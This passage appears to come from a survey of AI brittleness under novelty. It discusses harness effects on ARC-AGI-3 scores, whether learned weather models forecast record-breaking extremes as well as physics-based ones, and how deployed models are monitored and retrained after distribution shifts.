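*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, describes how each new version followed progress on the previous one. When the third version opened, The Decoder reported that the first two were effectively saturated, largely because of software that developers had built around the models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the new test, reports that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

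Scores on ARC-AGI-3 measure both whether a player wins and how efficiently. ARC Prize compares the player's number of actions on each level with the median for people who completed that level. A typical person therefore scores well below 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

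### Why the harness matters

A model plays these games through a harness, a program that sends it the state of the game, passes its actions back and determines what it can remember. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI examined the recordings and found that ARC Prize's standard harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

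In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On hidden games, Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves. It scored up to 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. Longer reasoning explains little of this difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness with the reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than at the maximum setting on the standard one. The article also warns against a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures come from different harnesses.

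The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between developers, and even with it the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. The other harness, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning, is a better test of whether the model can handle unfamiliar games. OpenAI trains its models with that reasoning available, so deleting it also changes the conditions the model was trained for. At the maximum reasoning setting, deleting the reasoning lowered Astra's score by 36 points, partly because Astra lost information and perhaps partly because it had little practice in writing notes for itself. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to win with either harness.

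Astra may not be alone in gaining so much from a better memory. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The company is describing its own product, and a harness can contain hints about the games as well as a memory.

### Practice on the format

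ARC Prize points out that nobody can memorise the games it uses for scoring, because it keeps them hidden. But it has published 25 other games, and a developer could train a model on those or on thousands of similar games it generated. The MuSR experiment suggests that such training would raise scores on the hidden games too. In its analysis of Astra, ARC Prize does not discuss what OpenAI trained the model on, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from practice on similar games.

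The recordings show that, when given a new game, Astra described the objects and rules in a compact notation it invented as it went along, and planned sequences of moves in that notation. On the harness with OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In a separate test, where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat and then a model of how the guards moved, and checked the program's predictions against the game. Practice on other games might teach a model to work like this, but it could not teach the model the rules of a game it had never seen.

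This behaviour complicates the comparative claim. The orbit network made good predictions without learning a consistent law. Astra also learned from data, but it built a mechanistic model of each game and used it to act. It could do this because players can experiment in the games and so gain the information that the learner in the two-worlds proof lacks.

### Two readings of the same scores

The launch scores can be read as evidence that brittleness persists. Models that had nearly mastered grid puzzles scored below 1% on games that untrained people could solve, which suggests that they had learned one type of puzzle and not how to deal with new types. But the gaps closed quickly, which may mean that brittleness can be repaired. The first version remained difficult for about five years. On the second, the scores in the table rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months, and on the third, scores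 rose from near zero to 62.7% in six months.

The scores that both sides cite depend on how and when the tests were made. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation designs its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a low score at launch partly reflects the choice of tasks that current models fail. It does not show how a model would do on a typical new task. The later scores come from models finished after the format was public. They show that the gap was not permanent, but not that models will have less trouble with the next unfamiliar format.

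The models that closed each gap were mostly new ones, with different training and better harnesses, and o3 did not improve on ARC-AGI-2 after its release. A company about to use an existing model for an unusual task should therefore give more weight to launch scores. The later scores matter more for the persistence claim, and they are evidence against it.

A fairer test of adaptation would use tasks that appeared after a model's training ended and that nobody chose for their difficulty. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is a single anecdote, and the game is a sequel, so the model's training data could have included a great deal about the original. ARC Prize cautions that its own games have fixed rules and definite goals, while many real situations have neither.

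## Learned and physics-based weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather forecasting provides new test cases every day, and nobody selects them for difficulty. It also allows a more direct test of the comparative claim than the tabular study of causal features, because learned models and models that solve physical equations forecast the same heatwaves, cold spells and storms.

### How the two kinds of model work

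A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and starts from an estimate of the current wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each cell. It solves equations for the motion of air and the transfer of heat to calculate the state a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast time. Researchers usually compare new models with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre's HRES forecast is a single run at high resolution. Its ensemble, IFS-ENS, consists of 50 runs with slightly different starting conditions. If 10 of the runs predict more than 40 °C in a city, the forecast probability of that event is 20%.

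A learned model uses a neural network instead of physical equations. Developers train it on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, typically using data from 1979 onwards. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time, predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, and then takes its own prediction as the next input. Once trained, the network needs far less computation than a physics-based model.

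### The case for a structural limit

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether learned models can forecast weather beyond the range of their training data. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the most extreme value in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the training period of almost all the models they tested. A later value beyond that extreme counted as a record. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands.

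Such a record lies outside the local training range, but it may not be entirely new to the model. London had never recorded 40 °C before 2022, but that temperature is common in Arizona summers, and the same network is trained on data from both. The forecast also starts from the weather several days earlier, which may be unremarkable.

Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the physics-based model HRES. Over all land cells and times in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi were more accurate than HRES for temperature at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three learned models were more accurate for wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. Its advantage was greatest in forecasts for the next few days and smaller beyond five days. The results for 2018 showed the same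 pattern.

The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too moderate when records occurred. The error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the models had a soft cap near the highest value in their local training data. Zhang calls this cap an implicit ceiling in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. Zhang and colleagues consider the pattern strong evidence of a "structural extrapolation problem". They argue that the networks interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical equations are not limited to the range of past weather.

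Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study left out rain and snow, because ERA5's estimates of them have large regional biases, and that it counted neighbouring cells in the same heatwave separately. It also covered only deterministic models, which issue one value per place and time. The researchers expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble because these train on the same data.

### Why a perfect forecast underpredicts records

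Two papers from October 2026 dispute this interpretation. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) point out that a deterministic model with the lowest possible squared error will underpredict records even if it extrapolates without difficulty.

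Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 44 degrees, and that no available information can tell which. The expected squared error of a forecast f is

½(f − 38)² + ½(f − 44)² = (f − 41)² + 9

The best forecast is therefore 41, a temperature that will not occur. If the old record is 42, this forecast never predicts a record, even though the temperature breaks the record half the time. The forecast is 3 degrees too low on days that reach 44 and 3 degrees too high on days that reach 38, but an evaluation restricted to records discards the 38-degree days.

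The error also grows with the margin. If 35, 39, 43 and 47 degrees are equally likely, the best forecast is again 41. Days above the old record of 42 average 45 degrees, so the forecast is 4 too low on them. On days at least 5 degrees above the record, it is 6 too low. Van Velthoven and colleagues give the general result. If μ is the mean of all possible outcomes Z, given the information available, then for any threshold u that the outcome may or may not exceed,

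E[μ − Z | Z > u] = μ − E[Z | Z > u] < 0

Raising u either makes this average error more negative or leaves it unchanged. Even a perfect forecast of the mean should therefore show growing underprediction, so this pattern alone does not indicate a ceiling.

HRES is a single physical run and does not estimate the mean. Wessel and colleagues argue that this explains its low error on records, but the example suggests that something else must contribute. Suppose a physical run ends at 38 or 44 degrees with equal probability, regardless of which occurs. On days that reach 44, it is exactly right half the time and 6 degrees too low the other half. On average it is again 3 degrees too low, and its mean squared error is 18, compared with 9 for the forecast of 41. To have a lower mean squared error than that forecast on those days, the run would have to reach 44 more than three-quarters of the time.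 It might do so because it contains more information about the coming weather or because it forecasts heat too often. The data that researchers treat as the truth may also favour it.

### Which data count as the truth

No instrument measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a gridded estimate. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual convention: they scored the standard learned models against ERA5, and scored HRES against HRES-fc0, the state from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against each reference. The table shows the typical error (root mean square error) of forecasts made two days ahead for records identified in ERA5.

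| | HRES, scored against ERA5 | GraphCast, scored against ERA5 | HRES, scored against HRES-fc0 | GraphCast, scored against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold records (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind records (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold records, changing the reference used to measure errors reverses the ranking of the models, even though the forecasts and the selected records stay the same. The ranking also reverses for ordinary weather, so most of this effect is unrelated to extrapolation. HRES keeps part of its advantage on heat records when each model's own reference is used both to select the records and to measure errors. HRES then has an error of 1.16 degrees and GraphCast 1.42, while their errors on all temperatures are almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.98. However, this comparison uses different records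 for the two models.

Because selecting observed extremes can distort a comparison, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both forecast a record. HRES still did better, but they scored both models against HRES-fc0. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check with the standard version of GraphCast. On heat, HRES had the lower error when both models were scored against HRES-fc0 (0.90 degrees versus 1.09), but GraphCast had the lower error when they were scored against ERA5 (1.07 versus 1.31).

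The wind results support the original study better. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records, whichever datasets were used to select the records and measure the errors. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 4,438 wind records and GraphCast only 1,210, while ERA5 has 2,676 and HRES-fc0 has 5,096. Forecasting more records than ERA5 has helps HRES in a test that ignores false alarms, but its advantage also holds against HRES-fc0, which has slightly more records than HRES forecast.

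### Misses and false alarms

A third paper from October 2026 has Zhang among its authors. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer learned model, Aurora. They used forecasts for 2022, between one and ten days ahead, and scored all four models against the analysis from which the forecasts start. From their error rates, one can calculate what each model forecast for every 1,000 records that occurred:

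| | Records correctly forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat: HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| Heat: GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Heat: Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Wind: HRES | 377 | 623 | 617 |
| Wind: GraphCast | 87 | 913 | 187 |
| Wind: Aurora | 98 | 902 | 55 |

HRES caught about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raised almost nine times as many false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only on observed records, HRES generally had the lowest error, as in the earlier study. With a weighted squared error that includes false alarms, the learned models did considerably better at longer lead times, and Aurora was usually best. Neither measure is neutral, because the first does not penalise false alarms and the second penalises them three times as heavily as comparable misses.

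Which model is better depends on how much each kind of error harms the user. HRES misses 263 fewer heat records than Aurora but issues 878 more false alarms. For someone who acts on the forecasts exactly as issued, HRES is therefore the better choice if a missed record does more harm than about 3.3 false alarms, as might well be the case for a hospital preparing for a deadly heatwave.

A user could also treat a forecast slightly below the record as a warning. Biegert and colleagues therefore separated a forecast's information about coming extremes from errors in its predicted values. The four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information, though Pangu-Weather's contained the least. The learned models thus provided about as much information as HRES about which records were coming, but their predicted values were too moderate. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based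 Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), by three of the same researchers and a colleague, had found that learned models often contain more information about extremes than HRES. Both studies recalibrated the forecasts using outcomes from the evaluation period itself. A forecaster would have to fit the recalibration on earlier years, so the practical gain could be smaller.

### Ensembles of learned forecasts

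A learned ensemble can avoid the problem with the mean by producing many possible outcomes. If 38 and 44 degrees are equally likely, a good ensemble has half its members near each value. It therefore gives a 50% chance of breaking a record of 42 degrees, even though its mean is 41.

Wessel and colleagues tested two such ensembles from Google on temperatures over land in 2022. WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a possible future state. WeatherNext 2, also known as FGN, produces different forecasts by varying the network itself. The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't, so both misses and false alarms worsen the score.

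| | Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records above every member of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | Baseline | 39–45% |
| IFS-ENS with a statistical correction | 14% better | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% better | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 9–17% |

The ranges cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every member of IFS-ENS had forecast 12 hours earlier, but the learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

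The statistical correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's complete misses by adjusting its average and spread with a few numbers fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The raw ensemble's main faults were therefore a persistent bias and too little spread, rather than a failure of its equations beyond past temperatures. But the learned ensembles still had better Brier scores than the corrected ensemble.

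These results are for forecasts scored against HRES-fc0. With ERA5 as the reference, the rankings depended on the measure and the time of day. HRES-fc0 had 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 had 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10% better than that of IFS-ENS at a lead time of three days and 19% better at three and a half. About half of the station records were still above the forecasts of all WeatherNext 2's ensemble members, compared with 62–63% for IFS-ENS. The study covers one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Wessel and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out limits on extrapolation.

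Another reason for caution is that some of Wessel and colleagues' 2022 records may have been within the range of WeatherNext 2's training data. They defined records against data from 1979–2017, but the version of the model that produced the 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only weather in 2022 that exceeded everything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2021. They tested WeatherNext 2 and three other learned ensembles at lead times of two to ten days, using a score based only on the part of the forecast beyond the old record.

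When scored against ERA5, all four models did better than IFS-ENS on heat and cold records. Two days ahead, their scores were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantages had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the models were 16–19% better, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. When scored against HRES-fc0, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally lost their advantage for heat that only just exceeded the record.

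Van Velthoven and colleagues also examined events further beyond the records, measuring the margin in standard deviations of the local monthly extremes. For heat at least two standard deviations above the old record, the learned models' advantage two days ahead rose to 55–62%, mainly because they gave fewer false alarms. IFS-ENS forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Only 28 cases did occur, and on those, WeatherNext 2's overall error was 18% larger than that of IFS-ENS. The evidence of skill on the events themselves is better for cold. On 203 equally extreme cases, WeatherNext 2 scored 0.38 degrees and IFS-ENS 0.74, where lower is better.

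For record heat and cold, the learned ensembles generally lost no more accuracy than the leading physics-based ensemble, and often lost less. These results count against the claim that learned models are more brittle than physics-based ones. For record wind, the comparison depends on the model, the lead time and the margin by which the record was broken.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

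Tests on real records cannot control how much similar weather a model's training data contained. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled this by removing storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. They trained one learned model, FourCastNet, on several versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015. From one version they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which took out a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. From a control version they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones.

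They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, using five training runs of each model and 51 starting conditions per storm. In ERA5, these storms' central pressure falls below about 970 hPa. The models trained on full and randomly reduced data forecast the drop in pressure fairly well, although they underestimated the storms somewhat. The model trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. If a forecast began after a storm had already passed the 988 hPa limit, this model predicted that the storm would weaken. Nothing in its output indicated that these forecasts were wrong, and it was about as accurate as the other models on ordinary weather and storm tracks.

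The argument about conditional means cannot explain this failure. All the models forecast the same storms, so selecting extreme outcomes would lower all their forecasts, but only the forecasts of the model trained without strong cyclones stopped near the limit of its training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence for an extrapolation problem than the growing errors on record-breaking events are. However, it does not include a physics-based model, and FourCastNet is an older design than the learned ensembles.

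Training on strong cyclones from another ocean partly made up for missing examples. When the researchers removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the models forecast strengthening in all the test storms in that ocean and pressures well below 970 hPa in many. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which remained in all the training data, did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to different physics, since heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts between air masses drive the systems outside the tropics. As in the experiments that removed drawings from image collections, performance depended on whether the training data included the relevant kind of example.

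*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines a natural case of such transfer, Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. GraphCast forecast it well. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a sign that learned models may be able to forecast a local record if its dynamics resemble those of past extremes elsewhere.

Newer learned ensembles predict where cyclones will go better than how strong they will be. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined 178 cyclones, most of which broke no record. They compared track forecasts for 41 storms from 2025, and for about 90% of these, FGN gave a higher probability than the physics-based IFS-ENS to the area where the storm went. But FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

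The training data may be responsible. ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds, and the two models' wind speeds remained close to ERA5's even after further training on HRES-fc0. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. Its developers report that it forecasts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based hurricane model, despite much coarser input data. If independent tests confirm this, better data can correct the underestimation of storms.

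### Forecasts in a warmer climate

A warming climate breaks heat records more often and by larger margins, so developers cannot rely on past data to contain enough examples. Rackow and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, found that learned models keep relatively robust short-term skill under climate change. Short forecasts have an advantage because they start from the current atmosphere, which is already warmer. This advantage helps a climate emulator, a learned model that generates decades of weather, less because it soon depends on its own output.

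One remedy is to add simulated extremes to the training data. Physics-based climate models can produce large numbers of plausible extremes, including some from much warmer climates. Zhang and colleagues recommend this in the press release on their study (KIT, 2026), along with hybrid models and extreme value statistics. A model trained on simulations also learns their errors, so its forecasts of unprecedented heat would depend on whether the physical model had simulated that heat correctly.

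### Learned parts in physical models

Physics-based models contain approximations that modellers fit to data. A grid cell several kilometres wide is too large to represent individual clouds or turbulence near the ground, so modellers use simplified formulas for the average effect of such processes. They adjust some constants in these formulas until the model agrees with observations. The basic equations of motion hold in any weather, but constants fitted to past conditions may not suit new ones. HRES and IFS-ENS can therefore extrapolate badly too, although their equations don't prevent them from forecasting values beyond the old record.

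Learned models depend on physics. ERA5 combines observations with a physical model, and most learned forecasts start from a state that a physical model helped to estimate. Although the networks in these tests have no physical laws built in, they learned from data that reflect those laws, which may help explain why they can forecast some weather beyond local records.

Hybrid models combine learned and physics-based forecasting. NeuralGCM solves equations for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere and uses a neural network for the smaller processes that would otherwise need simplified formulas. The network can still make errors in unfamiliar conditions, but the equations still govern how air moves between grid cells. Another approach uses only a neural network but adds a penalty during training when its predictions violate a physical law.

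Zhang and colleagues expect hybrid models to combine the efficiency of learning with the ability of physical models to extrapolate, but they did not test any. Physical constraints might help with storms. In a cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air towards the centre should roughly balance the forces that push it outwards, and Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre. But the model trained on strong cyclones also violated it and still forecast their pressure fairly well, so enforcing the balance might not be enough to forecast a storm stronger than any in the training data.

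The statistical correction to IFS-ENS combines physics and learning much more simply. For each grid cell and lead time, Wessel and colleagues fitted six numbers that adjust the ensemble's average, seasonal bias and spread. The corrected ensemble missed far fewer heat records, but records occurred only 72% as often as it forecast. Both Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues measured heat records using temperature two metres above the ground, which NeuralGCM does not forecast, so their rankings do not show whether a closer combination of physics and learning would do better.

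## Retraining after a shift, and shifts the model itself causes

A weather forecaster finds out within days whether a forecast was right, and the forecast does not change the weather. Many other systems lack one or both of these advantages. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and the interest rate it sets affects the outcome. These differences matter because a system that keeps learning can perform badly for a while after a shift, but it has to recover before the losses mount and before the next shift arrives.

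### What each step of the loop costs

Teams that maintain a model repeat four steps: they monitor it, label recent cases, retrain it and redeploy it. Suppose a model decides whether insurance claims are valid. It handles 10,000 claims a week and gets 2% wrong, until a shift raises its error rate to 8%. That adds 600 errors a week for as long as the old model stays in use. With invented times for each step, the bill looks like this:

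| Step | What happens | Time | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | An alarm based on incoming claims sounds | 2 weeks | 1,200 |
| Labelling | Investigators settle enough recent claims | 4 weeks | 2,400 |
| Retraining | Engineers clean the data and fit a new model | 1 week | 600 |
| Redeployment | They test the new model and replace the old one | 1 week | 600 |

With one such shift a year, the retraining loop removes most of the loss, and the average error rate over the year rises by only 0.9 percentage points. With six, the same loop removes hardly any of the loss, because the model in use is out of date for 48 of the 52 weeks, and the average rises by 5.5 points.

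Some repairs are faster than retraining. The team that ran Google's mammogram reader in London reset its threshold after about two weeks instead of retraining it. Labelling is often the slowest step, because more computing power doesn't make outcomes arrive sooner. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days, so some labels take two weeks to arrive. Labels are useful despite the delay because they lower the minimum error that Poudel's regime-arrival bound sets for a learner without them.

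Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the decision as a trade-off:

total cost = c × (number of retrainings) + Σₜ e × N × (error rate in period t)

Here c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period. Besides computing, c covers staff, data cleaning and the risk of replacing a model that works. If an error costs $20 and a retraining $60,000, the 600 extra errors a week cost $12,000, and retraining pays for itself in five weeks. If the shift added only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, recovering the cost of retraining would take almost six years.

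A drift alarm doesn't take this calculation into account. Regol and colleagues report that when retraining is expensive, methods that retrain whenever they detect a shift do so far too often. Their method uses a short history of earlier models to forecast how the current model and a retrained one would perform, and it consistently did better than existing methods on seven datasets, two of them synthetic. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that the harm from keeping a stale model also depends on which queries it receives. If the model has become wrong only about a rare kind of claim, retraining helps little.

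*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that vocabulary, topics, syntax and meaning shift over time in three popular text datasets used for training, and that language models do best on text from a period next to the one their training text came from.

### What monitoring cannot see

Suppose a court rules that insurers need not pay a certain kind of claim. Customers keep filing the same claims, so P(X) stays the same while P(Y|X) changes. An alarm calculated from the claims alone will therefore detect the ruling no better than chance. If engineers set it to give a false alarm in 5% of weeks, it will still sound in 5% of weeks after the ruling.

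*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that, for models that rank company shares, no summary of scores based only on the inputs can detect a pure concept shift better than chance. Some label-free detectors catch concept shifts in practice, but according to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), they assume that the inputs and the rule linking them to outcomes often change together.

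A few labels are enough to detect such a change. If investigators check 200 random claims a week, they should find about 4 errors before the ruling and 16 after it. An alarm set at 10 errors would go off falsely in fewer than 1% of weeks and miss the change in about 4%. The insurer would need labels for 2% of its claims, but it would still have to wait for the investigators.

Tracking the error rate does not reveal every change in the rule, either. In the earlier example of two clinics, the old rule stayed as accurate when depression became more common, although a better rule had become possible. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* cites Hinder and colleagues, who showed that no detector based on a model's loss alone can catch every such change.

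The opposite mistake is an alarm about a harmless shift. As *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out, a change in a feature that is pure noise alters the data but should not affect a model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues try to ignore such changes by measuring disagreement between models. Their method works in three steps:

1. They train a network whose last layer is a probability distribution over possible layers, so that they can draw many slightly different versions of the model.
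2. On held-out data from the training distribution, they record the largest share of cases on which any version disagrees with the average model. They repeat this on many samples to learn the normal range.
3. In use, they calculate the same share for new, unlabelled cases and raise an alarm if it is above, say, 95% of the earlier values.

Versions of the model that agree on familiar cases should disagree where the training data do not settle the answer. Nguyen and colleagues report few false alarms and a detection rate competitive with other methods. They prove guarantees under assumptions about the shift and the true labels, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The court ruling leaves the claims unchanged, so the versions would disagree no more than before. They would also agree if they all relied on the same shortcut.

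### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system could also examine cases one at a time and pass unfamiliar ones to a person. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a learner can acquire this ability. The training data contain only known classes, such as known diseases. In use, an unknown share of cases comes from other classes, and the learner must classify the known cases and flag the rest. The task is learnable for a given family of distributions if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every distribution in the family.

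If known and unknown classes can look alike, detecting the unknown ones is not learnable in general. Suppose 10% of patients with known diseases have a certain rash, and everyone with a new disease has it too. If 1% of future patients have the new disease, then among 1,000 patients, 99 with the rash have a known disease and 10 have the new one, so flagging the rash as a sign of the new disease causes more errors than ignoring it. If half of future patients have the new disease, the numbers are 50 and 500, and flagging the rash causes fewer errors. The training data are the same in both cases, so a model cannot learn from them whether to flag the rash.

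Learning can be impossible even when the classes never look alike. Fang, Li and colleagues prove that, in this case, the task is learnable for a standard type of neural network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the theorem alone does not guarantee success with a practical amount of data.

They also prove that detection is learnable in some cases, such as when the unknown images differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may depend on the distribution, and several of the negative results become positive. A hospital may therefore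 be able to build a detector that works for its own patients, but it cannot always know in advance how many records that will take.

### Models that adapt during use

Test-time adaptation skips the labelling step by updating the model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. A standard method, TENT, adjusts a small set of parameters that rescale the network's internal signals, to make its predictions more confident. This can help if an image has become noisier but its content is still recognisable. However, a network can also become more confident by giving the same few answers to every input, which researchers call collapse.

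Adaptation can help programs that detect AI-written text stay accurate. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that detectors trained on text from one language model do badly on text from others, but detectors that also learn from the unlabelled text they are checking remain accurate. People's writing changes too, and detectors trained on human text from 2010 increasingly mistake later human text for AI output. Pangram, a commercial detector, also has trouble with new language models at first. It recovers after a delay, once its developers have retrained it on labelled examples.

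Results on altered photographs are mixed. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) compares several methods on ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of alteration. In one of its test settings, TENT averaged 24% accuracy and a newer method, ReCAP, averaged 47%. TENT reached 70% on brightened pictures but only 1.5% on foggy ones, where another method, EATA, reached 46%. To catch a collapse, the paper's own method regularly reclassifies stored examples and resets the model if too large a share of them falls into a single class.

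Researchers disagree about how common collapse is. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) adapted models to 256 successive batches of small photographs without a reset and found no collapse. TENT's accuracy on noisy pictures was 74.4% at first and 76.4% when they returned after 160 batches of other alterations. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes models as highly prone to collapse over long periods and argues that the standard tests are unsuitable for revealing it. The two findings need not conflict, because the tests differ in scale. One of the second paper's tests runs through 15 alterations with 50,000 pictures each, and the first paper's pictures fall into only 10 classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

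A related problem is slow forgetting, which *AcTTA* (2026) attributes to repeated updates that overwrite what the network learned in training. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) finds that TENT gets worse as adaptation goes on. It also finds that a model that has forgotten its original task becomes less able to adapt to the new one. It therefore leaves the original network unchanged and adapts only a small added layer, which kept performance stable in its tests.

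Some language models also update themselves while they process text. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) warns that developers can easily mistake better prediction of the current text for lasting learning. It proposes testing whether the model still recalls a fact after the original text is gone, recognises it when reworded, and keeps its older knowledge.

None of these methods could respond correctly to the court ruling unless someone supplied information about it. The claims look the same as before, so adapting a model to them provides no basis for changing its answers.

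### Why refitting does not answer policy questions

In the cases so far, the shift came from outside, but using a model can also cause a shift, because people react to what its owner does with it. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) raised this problem for the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Their equations summarise how people and firms behave, and that behaviour depends on what people expect the government to do. A new policy therefore changes the equations economists use to evaluate it. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

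His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that higher inflation tends to go with higher output and lower unemployment. In Lucas's account, a seller who sees the price of her product rise cannot tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. She produces more only if the rise exceeds the inflation she expected. With an invented coefficient, the relationship is

output above trend (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

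Suppose output rises above trend by 0.5% for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expect. If people have expected 2% inflation for years, output in a year with 6% inflation is 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2% above trend. A model fitted to records from this period predicts that the government can have this extra output every year by keeping inflation at 6%. But once people expect 6%, the extra output is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0.

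Economists can refit the model after the change, and its forecasts for the next year will be accurate again. But the refitted model will imply that 10% inflation would raise output by 2%, which is the same mistake. Lucas acknowledged that forecasters regularly re-estimated their equations and adjusted them for recent errors, and that this worked well in the short term. He argued that forecasting well under the current policy is no evidence that a model can compare policies, which in Pearl's terms is a question about an intervention.

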